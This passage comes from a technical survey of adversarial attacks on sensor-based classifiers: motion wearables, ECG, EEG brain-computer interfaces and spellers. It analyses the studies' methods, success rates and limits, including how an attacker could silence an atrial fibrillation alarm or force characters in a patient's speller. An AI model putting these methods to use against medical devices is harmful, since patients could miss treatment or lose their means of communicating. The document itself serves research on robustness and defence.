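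On Opportunity, the attack improved gradually as more channels became accessible. The smart-home and DLA results changed in sharp steps, which Belkhouja and Doppa attribute to the smaller number of channels. With fewer channels, each extra one is a larger share of the input.

An attack through a few sensors can lower accuracy by more than 20 points. In a test of how fast their defence runs on a phone, Belkhouja and Doppa mention a drop of about 50 points on Opportunity with only 20% of the channels accessible, which is more than twice the 20-point drop, with fewer channels. A larger ε could explain the difference, but they do not give the ε for either result, so the figures are weak evidence of how strong a limited attack is at a given size of change.

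The smallest measured ε that changed the label was inversely proportional to the share of channels the attacker could access, as the FGSM calculation predicts for channels of similar influence. An attacker with few channels must therefore make larger changes, which are easier to notice beside the untouched channels. For example, ankle readings that show a jump while the chest and wrist readings show no movement are suspicious, even if the ankle readings look natural on their own.

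Belkhouja and Doppa found that universal attacks on the four datasets were stronger when channels were chosen by the ranking than when they were chosen at random. They also report that altering a few of the most critical channels can do more damage than altering a larger number of random ones. The search is therefore useful in practice even though it does not account for duplicates, but random choice is an easy baseline to beat.

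In the input-specific tests, the attacker could change only some channels but had to see all of them, because FGSM and PGD compute gradients on complete windows. An attacker who has taken over an ankle sensor would normally see only the ankle readings.

### An attack that sees only the ankle

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, tested an attacker who can read and change one device but has no live access to the others. They used all 23 signals in the MHEALTH dataset. The ankle and wrist devices each supply nine, from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, and the chest device supplies the other five. Each window had 500 time steps, or ten seconds. The target model combined convolutional and recurrent layers. They trained it on data from eight of the ten people in the dataset and used the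 other two as victims.

The attacker controlled the ankle device, or 39% of the channels, and wanted a particular wrong label. During the attack, a generator G received the ankle readings and produced a perturbation for them:

X′ = X + B ∘ G(B ∘ X)

The mask appears twice because it limits both what the attacker sees and what the attacker changes. The paper defines the perturbation at each moment using only readings up to that moment, so an attacker could in principle use the method on a live signal, although the experiments used recorded data.

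Training the generator is the hard part because the attacker needs to know how the target model responds to each altered window, but the model requires all 23 signals and the attacker has recorded only nine of them from the victim. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the estimator, to predict the wrist and chest readings from the ankle readings, using complete recordings of people other than the victims. Training the estimator against a discriminator made its estimates more realistic.

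The attacker passes the victim's ankle recordings through the estimator to obtain complete windows, then trains the generator on them until the target model returns the chosen label. The estimator is used only for training. During the attack, the classifier receives the real wrist and chest readings unchanged, and the generator's perturbation has to produce the chosen label in combination with them.

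Kurniawan and colleagues tested how much the attacker's knowledge mattered by training the generator on three kinds of data: the victims' real wrist and chest readings, estimates of those readings from an estimator trained on five people, and estimates from one trained on three. The average squared error of the estimates rose from 22.3 with five people to 30.1 with three. It rose most for running (78%) and least for standing (10%).

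When training used real readings, more than half of the attacks succeeded even for the hardest combination of true and chosen labels. Every attempt to make raising the arms look like bending the knees succeeded, while making jogging look like running was much harder. Attacks succeeded less often as the estimates became less accurate. With the three-person estimator, the attacker could still usually make raising the arms look like walking, but most attempts to make it look like jogging or jumping failed.

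Kurniawan and colleagues explain this difference using integrated gradients, a method for dividing a model's output among its inputs. The share of reading i in the score of class j is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂fⱼ(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where b is a baseline input, such as all zeros. The integral averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual window. When the attack turned raising the arms into walking, the altered ankle readings had the largest share in the score for walking. The attacker knows these readings exactly and so can compute their effect. Other successful attacks moved the window to a point where the untouched wrist and chest readings also counted towards the wrong label. Those attacks depend on accurate estimates of readings the attacker cannot see.

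The altered ankle readings did not need to resemble real walking, because the generator minimised only the target model's loss for the chosen label. Its objective did not penalise large changes or unnatural signals. The high success rates therefore do not show that the attack would escape a detector.

The attack is also not black-box, because Kurniawan and colleagues assume that the attacker has an accurate copy of the target model, either taken from an open model or stolen through queries. They leave inaccurate copies for future work. An attacker could train a substitute to get such a copy, but its errors would add to those in the estimates. The attack was also tested on only two people, and the generator was trained on recordings of both.

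The choice of device helped too. Kurniawan and colleagues trained a separate model on each device, and the ankle model did best, recognising an average of 96.5% of windows across the 12 activities, compared with 92.1% for the wrist and 84.2% for the chest. Using all three devices raised this only to 98.6%. Because the ankle alone was almost enough to classify the activities, this test does not show what an attacker could do through an arbitrary device.

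### Ankle, wrist and chest compared

In a follow-up study, *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023) attacked the classifier through each device in turn, including the other two devices, again with full information about the model. This time they trained the generator on data from eight people and tested it on data from the other two people.

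They also changed the target to a "feature-removable model", which is trained on windows with randomly chosen signals set to zero so that it can cope with missing sensors. Its outputs are independent probabilities that do not have to sum to 1. If the remaining signals are not enough to tell walking from climbing stairs, the model can give both a high probability.

With 12 activities, there are 132 pairs of a true label and a different chosen label. The table gives averages over these pairs, as well as the model's average precision when the device is missing. Precision for an activity is the share of the windows the model assigns to it that are labeled correctly.

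| Device | Signals | Attack success | Combinations with no success | Precision without the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | 9 | 83% | 17 of 132 | 97% |
| Wrist | 9 | 53% | 48 of 132 | 97% |
| Chest | 5 | 43% | 64 of 132 | 99% |

An attacker can therefore do considerable damage through any of the three devices, but the ankle device is by far the most effective. Its lead over the wrist device cannot be due to the number of signals, since both have nine. The devices rank in the same order by how well each recognises activities on its own.

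The attack's success also depends heavily on the true activity. When a person was running, an attacker controlling the ankle device could produce any of the other 11 labels every time. An attacker controlling the wrist device could only ever produce cycling, jogging and jumping, apparently because a false wrist signal cannot hide the running recorded by the ankle and chest.

These percentages are rough. All but one of the individual success rates are multiples of 10%, so the researchers probably tested most combinations on about ten windows. An attack counted as a success if the chosen label's probability exceeded 0.60, even if the true label's probability did too. The ankle attack failed completely on 17 combinations, whereas in the 2022 experiment the worst combination succeeded more than half the time. The earlier generator had learned from the victims' own data, which probably gave it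 an advantage, and the later target model had learned to work without some of its sensors.

The last column of the table shows that the model's average precision falls only from 98% to 97% when either the ankle or the wrist device is removed. A critical-channel search that removed devices and compared this average would rank the two equally and suggest that neither matters much. Yet attacks through each device succeeded more than half the time, and attacks through the ankle succeeded far more often than attacks through the wrist. An ordinary classifier would probably lose more accuracy without a device, so the search may work better on the models in MTS-AdLens than on this one.

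### How critical a device is for two activities

An average over all activities can hide a device that is essential for telling two of them apart. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata, in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, therefore define a device's "criticality" separately for each pair of activities. For a group of sensors g, a true activity i and a wrong label j, it is

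C(i, j) = (1/|Dᵢ|) × Σ Yⱼ(d)

where the sum runs over the windows d in Dᵢ, the set of windows of activity i, and Yⱼ(d) is the probability the feature-removable model gives label j without the sensors in g. A value near 1 means that the model mistakes i for j when those sensors are missing. Sensors belong to the same group if one attacker could compromise them together, for example because they share a location or an operating system. This avoids the problem of ranking channels that an attacker could never reach at the same time.

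On MHEALTH, most values were close to zero. Without the ankle device, however, the model assigned walking windows an average probability of 0.91 for climbing stairs. Without the wrist device, it assigned sitting windows 0.97 for standing and 0.92 for raising the arms. The measure also depends on direction, since without the ankle device, stair-climbing windows received an average probability of only 0.21 for walking. The chest values for standing and sitting are identical to the ankle values, which is probably a copying error.

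Kurniawan and colleagues write that a system is robust if every device has low criticality for the activities it must distinguish. Comparing their criticality values with the 2023 attack results shows why this claim is too strong. Both studies used the same dataset, network design and training settings.

| True activity → chosen label | Device | Criticality | Attack success through the device |
|---|---|---|---|
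| Sitting → standing | wrist | 0.97 | 100% |
| Walking → climbing stairs | ankle | 0.91 | 80% |
| Walking → climbing stairs | wrist | 0.02 | 100% |
| Running → sitting | ankle | 0.00 | 100% |
| Raising the arms → standing | ankle | 0.01 | 0% |

The model can easily distinguish running from sitting without the ankle device, but a false ankle signal still made it output "sitting" every time. Low criticality means that the model can recover once the operator identifies the compromised device and removes its readings. Until then, the attack can succeed. The proposal therefore depends on identifying the altered device. The same researchers developed a method for this in the 2023 study and published it as a journal article in 2024.

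Kurniawan and colleagues' remedy for high criticality is to add sensors until the remaining devices can distinguish the important activities. But they point out that each added device may also be vulnerable. If each device independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker would have a 14% chance of controlling at least one device out of three, and a 40% chance with ten. The threat is plausible, since they cite researchers who had falsified sensor data by compromising a fitness tracker's software or modifying a device's hardware.

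## Attacks on heart, brain and other health signals

If a classifier mislabels a heart recording, a patient may miss treatment they need or receive treatment they don't. Cardiologists routinely read these recordings, so researchers can ask them whether an altered recording still shows the same condition. This test is hard to run on motion data.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each lead is one channel. A smartwatch records a single lead, while a standard hospital recording has 12.

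### Smoothed attacks on single-lead recordings

The best-known ECG attack is white-box. Han, Hu and colleagues described it in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. They attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 PhysioNet competition, using 8,528 single-lead recordings from the competition, each 9 to about 60 seconds long. The network classifies recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms, or too noisy to read, with 88% accuracy.

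PGD, the standard iterative attack, left square steps in the trace that no heart would produce. Han and colleagues therefore made smoothing part of the attack:

x′ = x + (1/m) Σ (θ ∗ Kᵢ)

Here θ is the pattern the attack adjusts, and each Kᵢ is a filter with bell-shaped weights that replaces every value of θ with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack averages the results of m = 5 filters, which are 5 to 19 readings wide. It computes the gradient through the filters, so it looks for a pattern that still fools the network after smoothing.

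The attack changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Any wrong label counted as a success, except that atrial fibrillation recordings had to be relabeled "normal", which is the more dangerous error.

The perturbations did not have to be exact. From one adversarial recording, Han and colleagues made 1,000 variants by adding a little random noise and smoothing the result, and the network mislabelled all of them. Across the test set, noisy variants still fooled the network for 87.6% of the recordings on which the original attack had succeeded. This tolerance would help an attacker whose equipment cannot reproduce a signal precisely.

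*ECGadv* (2019) describes another white-box attack on single-lead recordings. The attack limits the perturbation's roughness instead of its L2 size, and most people in a survey found the resulting changes harder to see.

### A label-only attack on the same data

Lam and colleagues used their label-only boundary attack against a different network, which was trained for the same competition and had an accuracy of 79%. They tested ten pairs of recordings for each of the 12 combinations of original and chosen label, 120 pairs in total.

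The black-box attack produced signals closer to the originals than the white-box attack from *ECGadv* did, with an average L2 distance of 10.9 compared with 28.5. Over 9,000 normalised readings, that is a typical change of about 0.11 per reading instead of 0.30.

A five-reading smoothing filter left the traces jagged, so Lam and colleagues tried wider filters and settled on 41 readings, or 0.14 seconds. They chose this width using the ten worst of the same 120 pairs, so the final results may be slightly better than they would be on new recordings.

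Their success rate was 98.3%, which is not comparable with the 74% above. An attack counted as successful if the network gave the chosen label and a physician still gave the original one. The attack starts from a real recording of the chosen class and never leaves that class, so the first condition always holds. The 98.3% therefore mainly measures how often physicians still recognised the original rhythm. The only failures were two recordings of other rhythms that the attack disguised as noise.

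### Twelve leads and a visible change

*SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) computes a universal perturbation for 12-lead ECGs. Jia and Liao argue that the usual limit of about 10 microvolts is too tight for a universal attack, because heartbeats differ so much between people. They allow 100 microvolts on the limb leads and the first chest lead, and 200 on the other five chest leads. They also require the perturbation to be smooth and stay below 15 Hz.

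The attacker needs the gradients of one convolutional network to compute the pattern, then applies it to other networks. For comparison, Jia and Liao computed a universal perturbation with DeepFool, then filtered it to meet the same limits. The table shows the share of recordings whose predicted label changed.

| Recordings | Network | SCAR | DeepFool, filtered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | CNN (source) | 82.5% | 80.3% |
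| PTB-XL | ResNet | 58.1% | 16.6% |
| PTB-XL | convolutional layers and Transformer | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| CPSC2018 | CNN | 29.2% | 25.3% |
| Chapman-Shaoxing | CNN | 35.4% | 31.1% |

Building the limits into the search greatly strengthened the attack on the ResNet, a deeper convolutional network, but slightly weakened the attack on the Transformer and made little difference elsewhere. On recordings from the other two collections, the pattern fooled the classifier only about a third of the time. An attacker who knows neither the network nor the patients should expect a success rate closer to that than to 82%.

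About 90% of the successful attacks produced the label "myocardial infarction" (heart attack), although SCAR did not target any particular label. The attack pattern raises the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat, and cardiologists look for this rise as one sign of a heart attack. If a cardiologist would also read the altered trace as a heart attack, SCAR endangers the patient but does not reveal a flaw in the network.

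### How clinicians judged the altered traces

The ECG studies asked clinicians different questions, and the answers do not all support the claim that the changes are invisible.

| Study | Judges | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | two specialists | decide whether 250 pairs of original and altered traces show the same class | same class in 98.6% of pairs |
| Han and colleagues | clinicians who read ECGs | pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs | correct for 62% of smoothed traces and 95% of PGD traces |
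| *ECGadv* | cardiologists | label 48 shuffled traces, 36 of them altered | altered traces always got the same label as their originals |
| Lam and colleagues | two physicians | label the altered traces | same label as the original for 98.3% |
| Jia and Liao | cardiologists, number not given | judge whether the change looks like real disease | plausible up to 200 microvolts |

It is easier to alter a recording without changing the diagnosis a clinician would give than to make the alteration undetectable. Han and colleagues call their smoothed examples indistinguishable from the originals, but clinicians scored 62% in their second test, where guessing would have given 50%, so they could apparently see a slight difference in some pairs. A clinician at work, however, has no original for comparison and is not looking for tampering. The shuffled test in *ECGadv* is closer to that situation, though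 it used only 12 original recordings.

Lam and colleagues explain why physicians and networks respond differently. In one example, the attack added a gentle waviness between heartbeats, and the network changed its label from normal rhythm to atrial fibrillation. The physicians still saw regular beats, each preceded by the small bump called a P wave, and labelled the trace normal.

### From software to electrodes

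*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* gives the clearest measure of how much less effective an ECG attack is on physical signals than in software. The injected signal has to work on any type of heartbeat and at any position within it. It also has to pass through the recording's noise filters and be too weak for the software to count as an extra beat.

The success rate reached 65.4% in software. In the live measurements described earlier, only three to five of the 40 injections per trial (8% to 13%) changed the diagnosis. These injections made a healthy person's heartbeats look abnormal. The experimenters expect hiding a real arrhythmia to work the same way with a different target label, but they did not test it.

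They also considered who might want to carry out such an attack. Patients, who have access to the device because they wear it, might hide an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treatment. Hospital staff could create false diagnoses to charge for unnecessary procedures. Manufacturers have the best access to the hardware, while insurers and pharmacies might profit but would need an accomplice.

### Universal perturbations for brain signals

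An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, often with dozens of channels. A brain-computer interface classifies short stretches of this signal, called trials, and turns the labels into commands.

Zhang and Wu first showed in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) that adversarial examples fool convolutional networks for EEG and can transfer to networks the attacker knows nothing about. They computed a separate perturbation for each input, while Liu, Meng and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019), used gradients from batches of trials to compute universal perturbations, which are designed to work across many inputs.

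The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the classifier detects the P300, a brain response that appears when a person sees the image they are waiting for. In the second, it detects the brain's response to being told of an error. In the third, it recognises which of four movements a person is imagining. The table shows results for EEGNet, a compact convolutional network, when training and test data came from the same person. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, so a classifier that always gives the same label scores no better than guessing.

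| | P300 | Error response | Imagined movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 26 | 9 |
| Channels | 32 | 56 | 22 |
| Balanced accuracy, no attack | 79% | 73% | 61% |
| With random noise | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| With a universal perturbation, white-box | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| With a perturbation from a different network | 50% | 61% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

With full access, the perturbation made the classifier useless on all three tasks. Ordinary accuracy on the P300 task fell from 81% to 17%. This looks worse than guessing because only one of the six images was the target, so a classifier that labels every trial "target" is right about 17% of the time. On the imagined movement task, noise alone lowered accuracy considerably, so the perturbation caused only part of the fall.

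The fourth result comes from a substitute with another architecture, DeepCNN. The attacker had the target's entire training set, which Liu and colleagues call a grey-box setting, but transfer was still uneven. The accuracy of a different target network for imagined movement, ShallowCNN, fell from 74% to 35% with a perturbation from DeepCNN but only to 64% with one from EEGNet.

Liu and colleagues write that their attacker does not need to know when a trial starts or how many channels it has. This applies only to a smaller version of the pattern, which they trained at random positions in time and across channels. The main results come from patterns aligned with the trial. The smaller pattern could push trials towards a chosen label, but became less effective as it covered fewer channels or a shorter time. Adding the same signal to every channel would be easier in practice, but this also weakened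 the attack and had no effect on ShallowCNN for imagined movement.

Liu and colleagues plotted examples and concluded that the changes were barely visible. No clinician judged these traces, so the evidence is much weaker than that from the ECG tests.

### Black-box attacks on EEG with few queries

*Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jiang, Zhang and Wu, 2019) considers a much more limited attacker, who sees only labels and has recordings of one or two people who are not in the target model's training data. It uses the same datasets and networks as the work by Liu and colleagues.

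The attacker trains a substitute, and the method's contribution is to choose queries near the boundary between two classes:

1. Take two trials with different labels.
2. Repeatedly halve the gap between them, using the substitute's labels, until the pair lies close to its boundary. This uses no queries to the target.
3. Move sideways from the midpoint in a random direction, so that the new trials do not all cluster in one place.
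4. Ask the target to label the resulting trial, and add it to the substitute's training data.

The experiments allowed 400 of these queries. In the published procedure, the target must also label the 400 trials in the starting set, so the total appears to be 800. That is still far fewer than the roughly 31,600 queries Lam and colleagues needed for one heart recording.

The attack used the trained substitute model to compute a one-step FGSM perturbation for each trial. The table shows the accuracy of EEGNet as the target model. Random perturbations of the same size had almost no effect on accuracy for P300 and error-response trials, and reduced it by two percentage points for imagined-movement trials.

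| Substitute | P300 | Error response | Imagined movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74% | 76% | 55% |
| EEGNet | 55% | 37% | 32% |
| DeepCNN | 41% | 37% | 36% |
| ShallowCNN | 73% | 74% | 40% |

An attacker who chose ShallowCNN as the substitute would conclude that two of the three tasks were almost immune. Real attackers don't know the target's architecture, so their choice of substitute is partly luck, although they could train several and compare them.

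Jiang and colleagues report that their method of choosing queries beat an earlier one by 13 percentage points on P300 trials with a DeepCNN substitute, but the gain in balanced accuracy was only about five points. Their better evidence is that, on P300, 3,000 queries did about as much damage as 6,200 with the earlier method when the substitute and target were both EEGNet. They judged the visibility of the perturbations by looking at their own plots.

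More recent work tests other kinds of access. *SAFE* (2026) evaluates a defence for brain-computer interfaces against two black-box attacks, Square and the label-only RayS. These attacks may change readings by up to 10% of the signal's standard deviation, twice the largest change allowed for the white-box attacks. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) considers developers who build a private classifier on top of a publicly released EEG network. The attacker can compute perturbations on the public network without querying the private classifier.

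### Brain-computer spellers

A speller lets people type by looking at characters on a screen, which may be the only way someone with advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) can communicate. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked two kinds of speller.

The P300 speller shows a grid of 36 characters and flashes its rows and columns in turn. The user's brain responds when the row or column containing the desired character flashes, and the computer picks the character where the row and column with the strongest responses cross. The attacker computes a 350-millisecond pattern that makes a signal without this response look like one with it, then adds the pattern whenever the row or column of the attacker's chosen character flashes. On 64-channel recordings from two people, the speller produced the attacker's character more than 90% of the time on average. Random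 noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The attack also worked on recordings from eight people with ALS.

In the second kind of speller, each of 40 characters flickers at its own frequency, and the user's brain signal contains the frequency of the character they are looking at. The computer compares nine EEG channels with reference waves at all 40 frequencies. The attacker adds a weak signal, with about 6% of the EEG's amplitude, at the frequency of another character. The test used the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. For six of them, the attack produced the attacker's chosen character 70% to 100% of the time, and it was less successful for the other two.

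Neither attack is black-box, because the attacker needs recordings from the user and knowledge of how the speller classifies them. Even a small delay also ruins the P300 attack. The flicker attack tolerates delays, probably because the reference waves include both a sine and a cosine at each frequency, so a shifted wave matches them equally well.

Users would see the wrong characters appear and could stop typing. Zhang and colleagues point out that this may not protect a patient with no other way to communicate. If the patient gives up, doctors may conclude that they cannot communicate at all.

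### Suppressing an alarm

Monitoring systems rarely act on a single label. Suppose a wearable sounds an alarm only after it labels three consecutive 30-second windows as atrial fibrillation, and that it labels every window correctly when it isn't under attack. Suppose also that an attacker suppresses the atrial fibrillation label in each window with probability s = 0.74, the success rate that Han and colleagues measured. This assumption is generous to the attacker, because the measured attack was white-box and needed each complete recording, and its 74% success rate was for all classes, not for atrial fibrillation alone.

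If the windows are independent, the chance that three in a row escape the attack is 0.26³ ≈ 1.8%. The attacker therefore keeps the alarm silent for the first three windows 98% of the time. For longer episodes, the chance U(n) that no alarm has sounded after n windows follows from

U(n) = U(n − 1) − s(1 − s)³ · U(n − 4)

with U(0) = U(1) = U(2) = 1 and U(3) = 1 − (1 − s)³. The subtracted term is the chance that the alarm first sounds at window n, which requires one suppressed window followed by three that escape.

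Successes on neighbouring windows are unlikely to be independent, since the windows come from the same person, often in the same posture. The table compares independence with two other cases. In the "runs" case, each window has a 50% chance of repeating the previous result, and otherwise its result is drawn independently. In the "all or nothing" case, the attack works on every window for 74% of people and on none for the rest.

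| Length of episode | Independent | Runs | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 windows (1.5 minutes) | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| 10 windows (5 minutes) | 89% | 65% | 74% |
| 20 windows (10 minutes) | 78% | 40% | 74% |
| 120 windows (1 hour) | 20% | 0.4% | 74% |

Dependence can therefore help either the patient or the attacker. When the attack's failures come in short runs, three windows in a row are more likely to escape it, which helps the patient. But if some people are persistently more susceptible than others, the attacker can silence their alarms indefinitely. The attack on the flicker speller suggests that such differences exist, because it worked almost every time on some users but much less often on two others.

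The alarm rule affects whether the alarm sounds as much as the attack does. If one abnormal window were enough to trigger the alarm, an attacker with the same success rate would keep it silent for ten independent windows only 5% of the time, instead of 89%. Designers require several abnormal windows to avoid false alarms, and the rule does this well. At the hardware ECG attack's success rate of roughly 10%, three given heartbeats in a row would all be falsely classified as abnormal only 0.1% of the time if the results were independent.

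## Why multichannel sensor classifiers are vulnerable

Attacks succeed on motion, heart, brain and Wi-Fi signals, and on several kinds of neural network. Some researchers attribute this vulnerability to the number of values in a window, and others to what the classifier learns from those values or how engineers build and train it. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about which classifiers are easiest to fool.

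### Many small changes

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM, argues that even a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough values.

Consider a linear score, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, that is positive when a classifier scores "walking" above "climbing stairs". Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, and the attacker moves every value by 0.1 in the direction that lowers s. Each change lowers s by only 0.001 on average, but the total is 0.384 over the 384 values of a three-channel window and 1.152 over the 1,152 values of a nine-channel window.

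If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability of walking divided by the probability of climbing stairs, a window with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.35 starts at 0.572. The attack on three channels lowers the score to 0.188, which is too small a drop to change the label, but the attack on nine channels lowers it to −0.58 and changes the label. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.02 or 0.03.

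This calculation assumes that the average weight stays the same as the window grows, but engineers usually start training with smaller weights when a network has more inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, at the start of training, the effect of a small perturbation on common networks grows with the square root of the number of inputs. At that rate, tripling the inputs would raise the shift from 0.384 to about 0.67 instead of 1.152. The paper's experiments also suggest that a form of PGD-based training can remove the dependence on input size.

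Within a single network, the evidence fits the argument well. Belkhouja found that an attacker with access to fewer channels needs a larger ε. Comparisons between networks are less clear. Rathore and colleagues attacked each axis of the UWave gestures separately, then all three joined into one series three times as long. Under FGSM, accuracy fell to 30% to 40% of its original level on the single axes and to 20% on the joined series, which fits the argument. But their universal perturbation did the most damage on the x axis alone.

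The most thorough test of how input size affects vulnerability uses images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several sizes, trained 16 models at each size, and measured the mean squared change PGD needed to fool a model on 90% of images. For the most robust model at each size, the required change fell about sixfold on one dataset and more than twentyfold on another as the images grew from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels.

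However, the larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total L2 size of the perturbation rises if the mean squared change falls by less than a factor of 39. In these two cases, the L2 size rose by factors of about 2.6 and 1.3. Whether large inputs are easier to attack therefore depends partly on whether the limit applies to each value or to the whole perturbation, although some undefended networks did become easier to fool by both measures. Even the smallest images had 12,288 values, far more than the sensor windows described here.

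Some theorists argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable when the input has many dimensions. Their proofs assume that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space of possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy a tiny share of that space, and that the share shrinks as the images get larger. A robust classifier could therefore exist in principle. They leave open whether the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

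### Redundant channels

Extra channels often repeat information. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) attacks an activity classifier with nine channels, all derived from one accelerometer and one gyroscope. Two three-axis sensors give only six readings at a time, so at least three of the nine channels must be processed versions of others.

Adding inputs may not make a classifier more vulnerable if the new inputs are redundant. Suppose an engineer adds two copies of each of three channels, and the classifier divides each original weight equally among the three versions. The average weight falls from 0.01 to 0.0033, so changing all 1,152 values by 0.1 still moves the score by 0.384. An attacker with a limit on L2 size would do worse than before, because the most damaging perturbation of a given size would move the score by a factor of √3 less.

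But training does not have to divide the weight equally. If channels A and B always have the same reading in natural data, weights of 1 and 0 give the same score as weights of 5 and −4, so training on that data cannot distinguish the two classifiers. A change of 0.1 to each channel, however, can move the first score by 0.1 and the second by 0.9. In practice, sensor noise makes even duplicate channels differ slightly, which somewhat discourages the second solution during training.

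Redundancy between sensor channels can help an attacker by creating directions in the input space along which natural signals hardly vary. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) cites earlier work in which adversarial examples tended to lie in such directions and vulnerability increased with the number of these directions.

A realistic limit on the attacker would rule out many of these directions. In the CERN system, two monitors respond to the same particle beam, so much of the natural variation appears in both channels. Fink and colleagues therefore split each perturbation into a part that both channels share and a separate part for each channel, with its own limit. If the limit on the separate parts is tight, the attacker cannot push related channels far apart.

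### Reliance on a few channels

A classifier may also be vulnerable because it depends on a small part of its input, though this mainly explains attacks with limited access. In the linear example, an attacker who controls one of three channels can move the score by 0.128 if the weights are equal, but by 0.384 if that channel carries all the weight. An attacker who controls all three can move it by 0.384 in either case. Uneven reliance therefore does not explain why attacks on every channel succeed under an L∞ limit, although it helps an attacker under an L2 limit.

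The critical-channel search described earlier supports this explanation, but it measures reliance on a channel by setting that channel to zero. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested what zeroing a channel measures in EEG foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unlabelled recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. Some of these models accept any number of channels, so the experimenters could either zero a channel or remove it.

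Setting each channel to zero with a probability of 50% reduced the accuracy of a model called BrainOmni by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Leaving the channels out instead reduced it by only 2.4 points. For another model, NeuroRVQ, the losses were 11.9 and 4.8 points. Most of the models' apparent reliance on these channels was therefore a reaction to the zeros. Of the models tested, BrainOmni also withstood added noise best, so a large loss under zeroing does not mean that a model is fragile in general.

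Testing a channel by leaving it out also has a weakness, because neighbouring electrodes record similar signals and can make up for the loss. The attacks through the ankle device showed that a classifier can perform well without a device's data and still misclassify when that device sends false readings.

Širca and colleagues also tested wrong readings by adding noise to the signals from selected regions of the scalp. With noise at twice the power of the signal, every model lost more accuracy when the noise affected the region that should matter for the task than when it affected a control region. So the models do rely on some channels more than others, but zeroing channels exaggerates the effect for some models.

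### Fragile patterns that models share

A classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, including patterns that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Sah and Ghasemzadeh use this idea, which comes from research on images, to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Two models that learn from similar data pick up many of the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools both.

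If this idea is right, a target model that shares many patterns with the source model should also classify the source's unaltered data well. They tested this by plotting that accuracy against the success of targeted BIM attacks for several source and target models, and concluded that the two rise together.

The results for body positions do not fit this conclusion. In all three cases, the target model correctly labelled only 19% to 24% of the source windows, yet targeted attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time from wrist to chest and almost never in the other two cases. A difference of four or five points in accuracy can hardly explain this. The transfer between groups of people in MHEALTH does not fit the conclusion either, because targeted attacks failed even though the target model labelled most of the source group's windows correctly.

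The choice of target label may explain part of the contradiction. The attacks between body positions aimed for "sitting" and the attacks between people in MHEALTH aimed for "walking". If the chest model already labelled many unaltered wrist windows "sitting", some of the 80% would have been labelled that way without the attack. Sah and Ghasemzadeh could check this by counting how many unaltered wrist windows the chest model labels "sitting".

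*SW-ProxyCE* provides better evidence that shared features carry vulnerability from one model to another. The attacker has 20 labelled trials per class and the public EEG encoder that the private models use to turn recordings into features. The attacker averages the features of each class, then uses FGSM with ε = 0.1 to push a trial's features away from the average for its class.

The attack reduced balanced accuracy by an average of 31.8 percentage points on targets that kept the encoder unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features. The drop was 14.0 points on targets that retrained the whole network, which alters the features. The attack was therefore weaker when the target's features had moved further from the public ones, as the shared-pattern explanation predicts. However, all these models started from the same parameters, so the result does not show that networks trained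 separately from scratch would learn the same fragile patterns.

Širca and colleagues found a possible case of classifiers relying on a predictive signal other than the one they were meant to detect. On two datasets of real and imagined movements, most models lost more accuracy without the control region than without the region expected to carry the movement signal. The researchers attribute this to eye movements that contaminate the recordings. A classifier can score well by detecting these eye movements, but an attacker could then imitate them instead of the brain activity for a movement.

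### High-frequency detail

A person walking at two steps a second produces a signal that repeats at about 2 Hz, while a sensor sampling at 50 Hz can record frequencies up to 25 Hz. Much of the faster detail is noise, although heel impacts also produce high frequencies. If a classifier uses this detail to tell activities apart, an attacker can alter it without affecting the visible movement.

Convolutional filters can easily become sensitive to fast changes. A filter with weights of −1 and 1 subtracts each reading from the next. Adding 0.1 to every reading does not change its output, but alternately adding and subtracting 0.1 changes the output by 0.2 at every step. A filter with two weights of ½ averages adjacent readings, so it preserves the constant offset and cancels the alternation.

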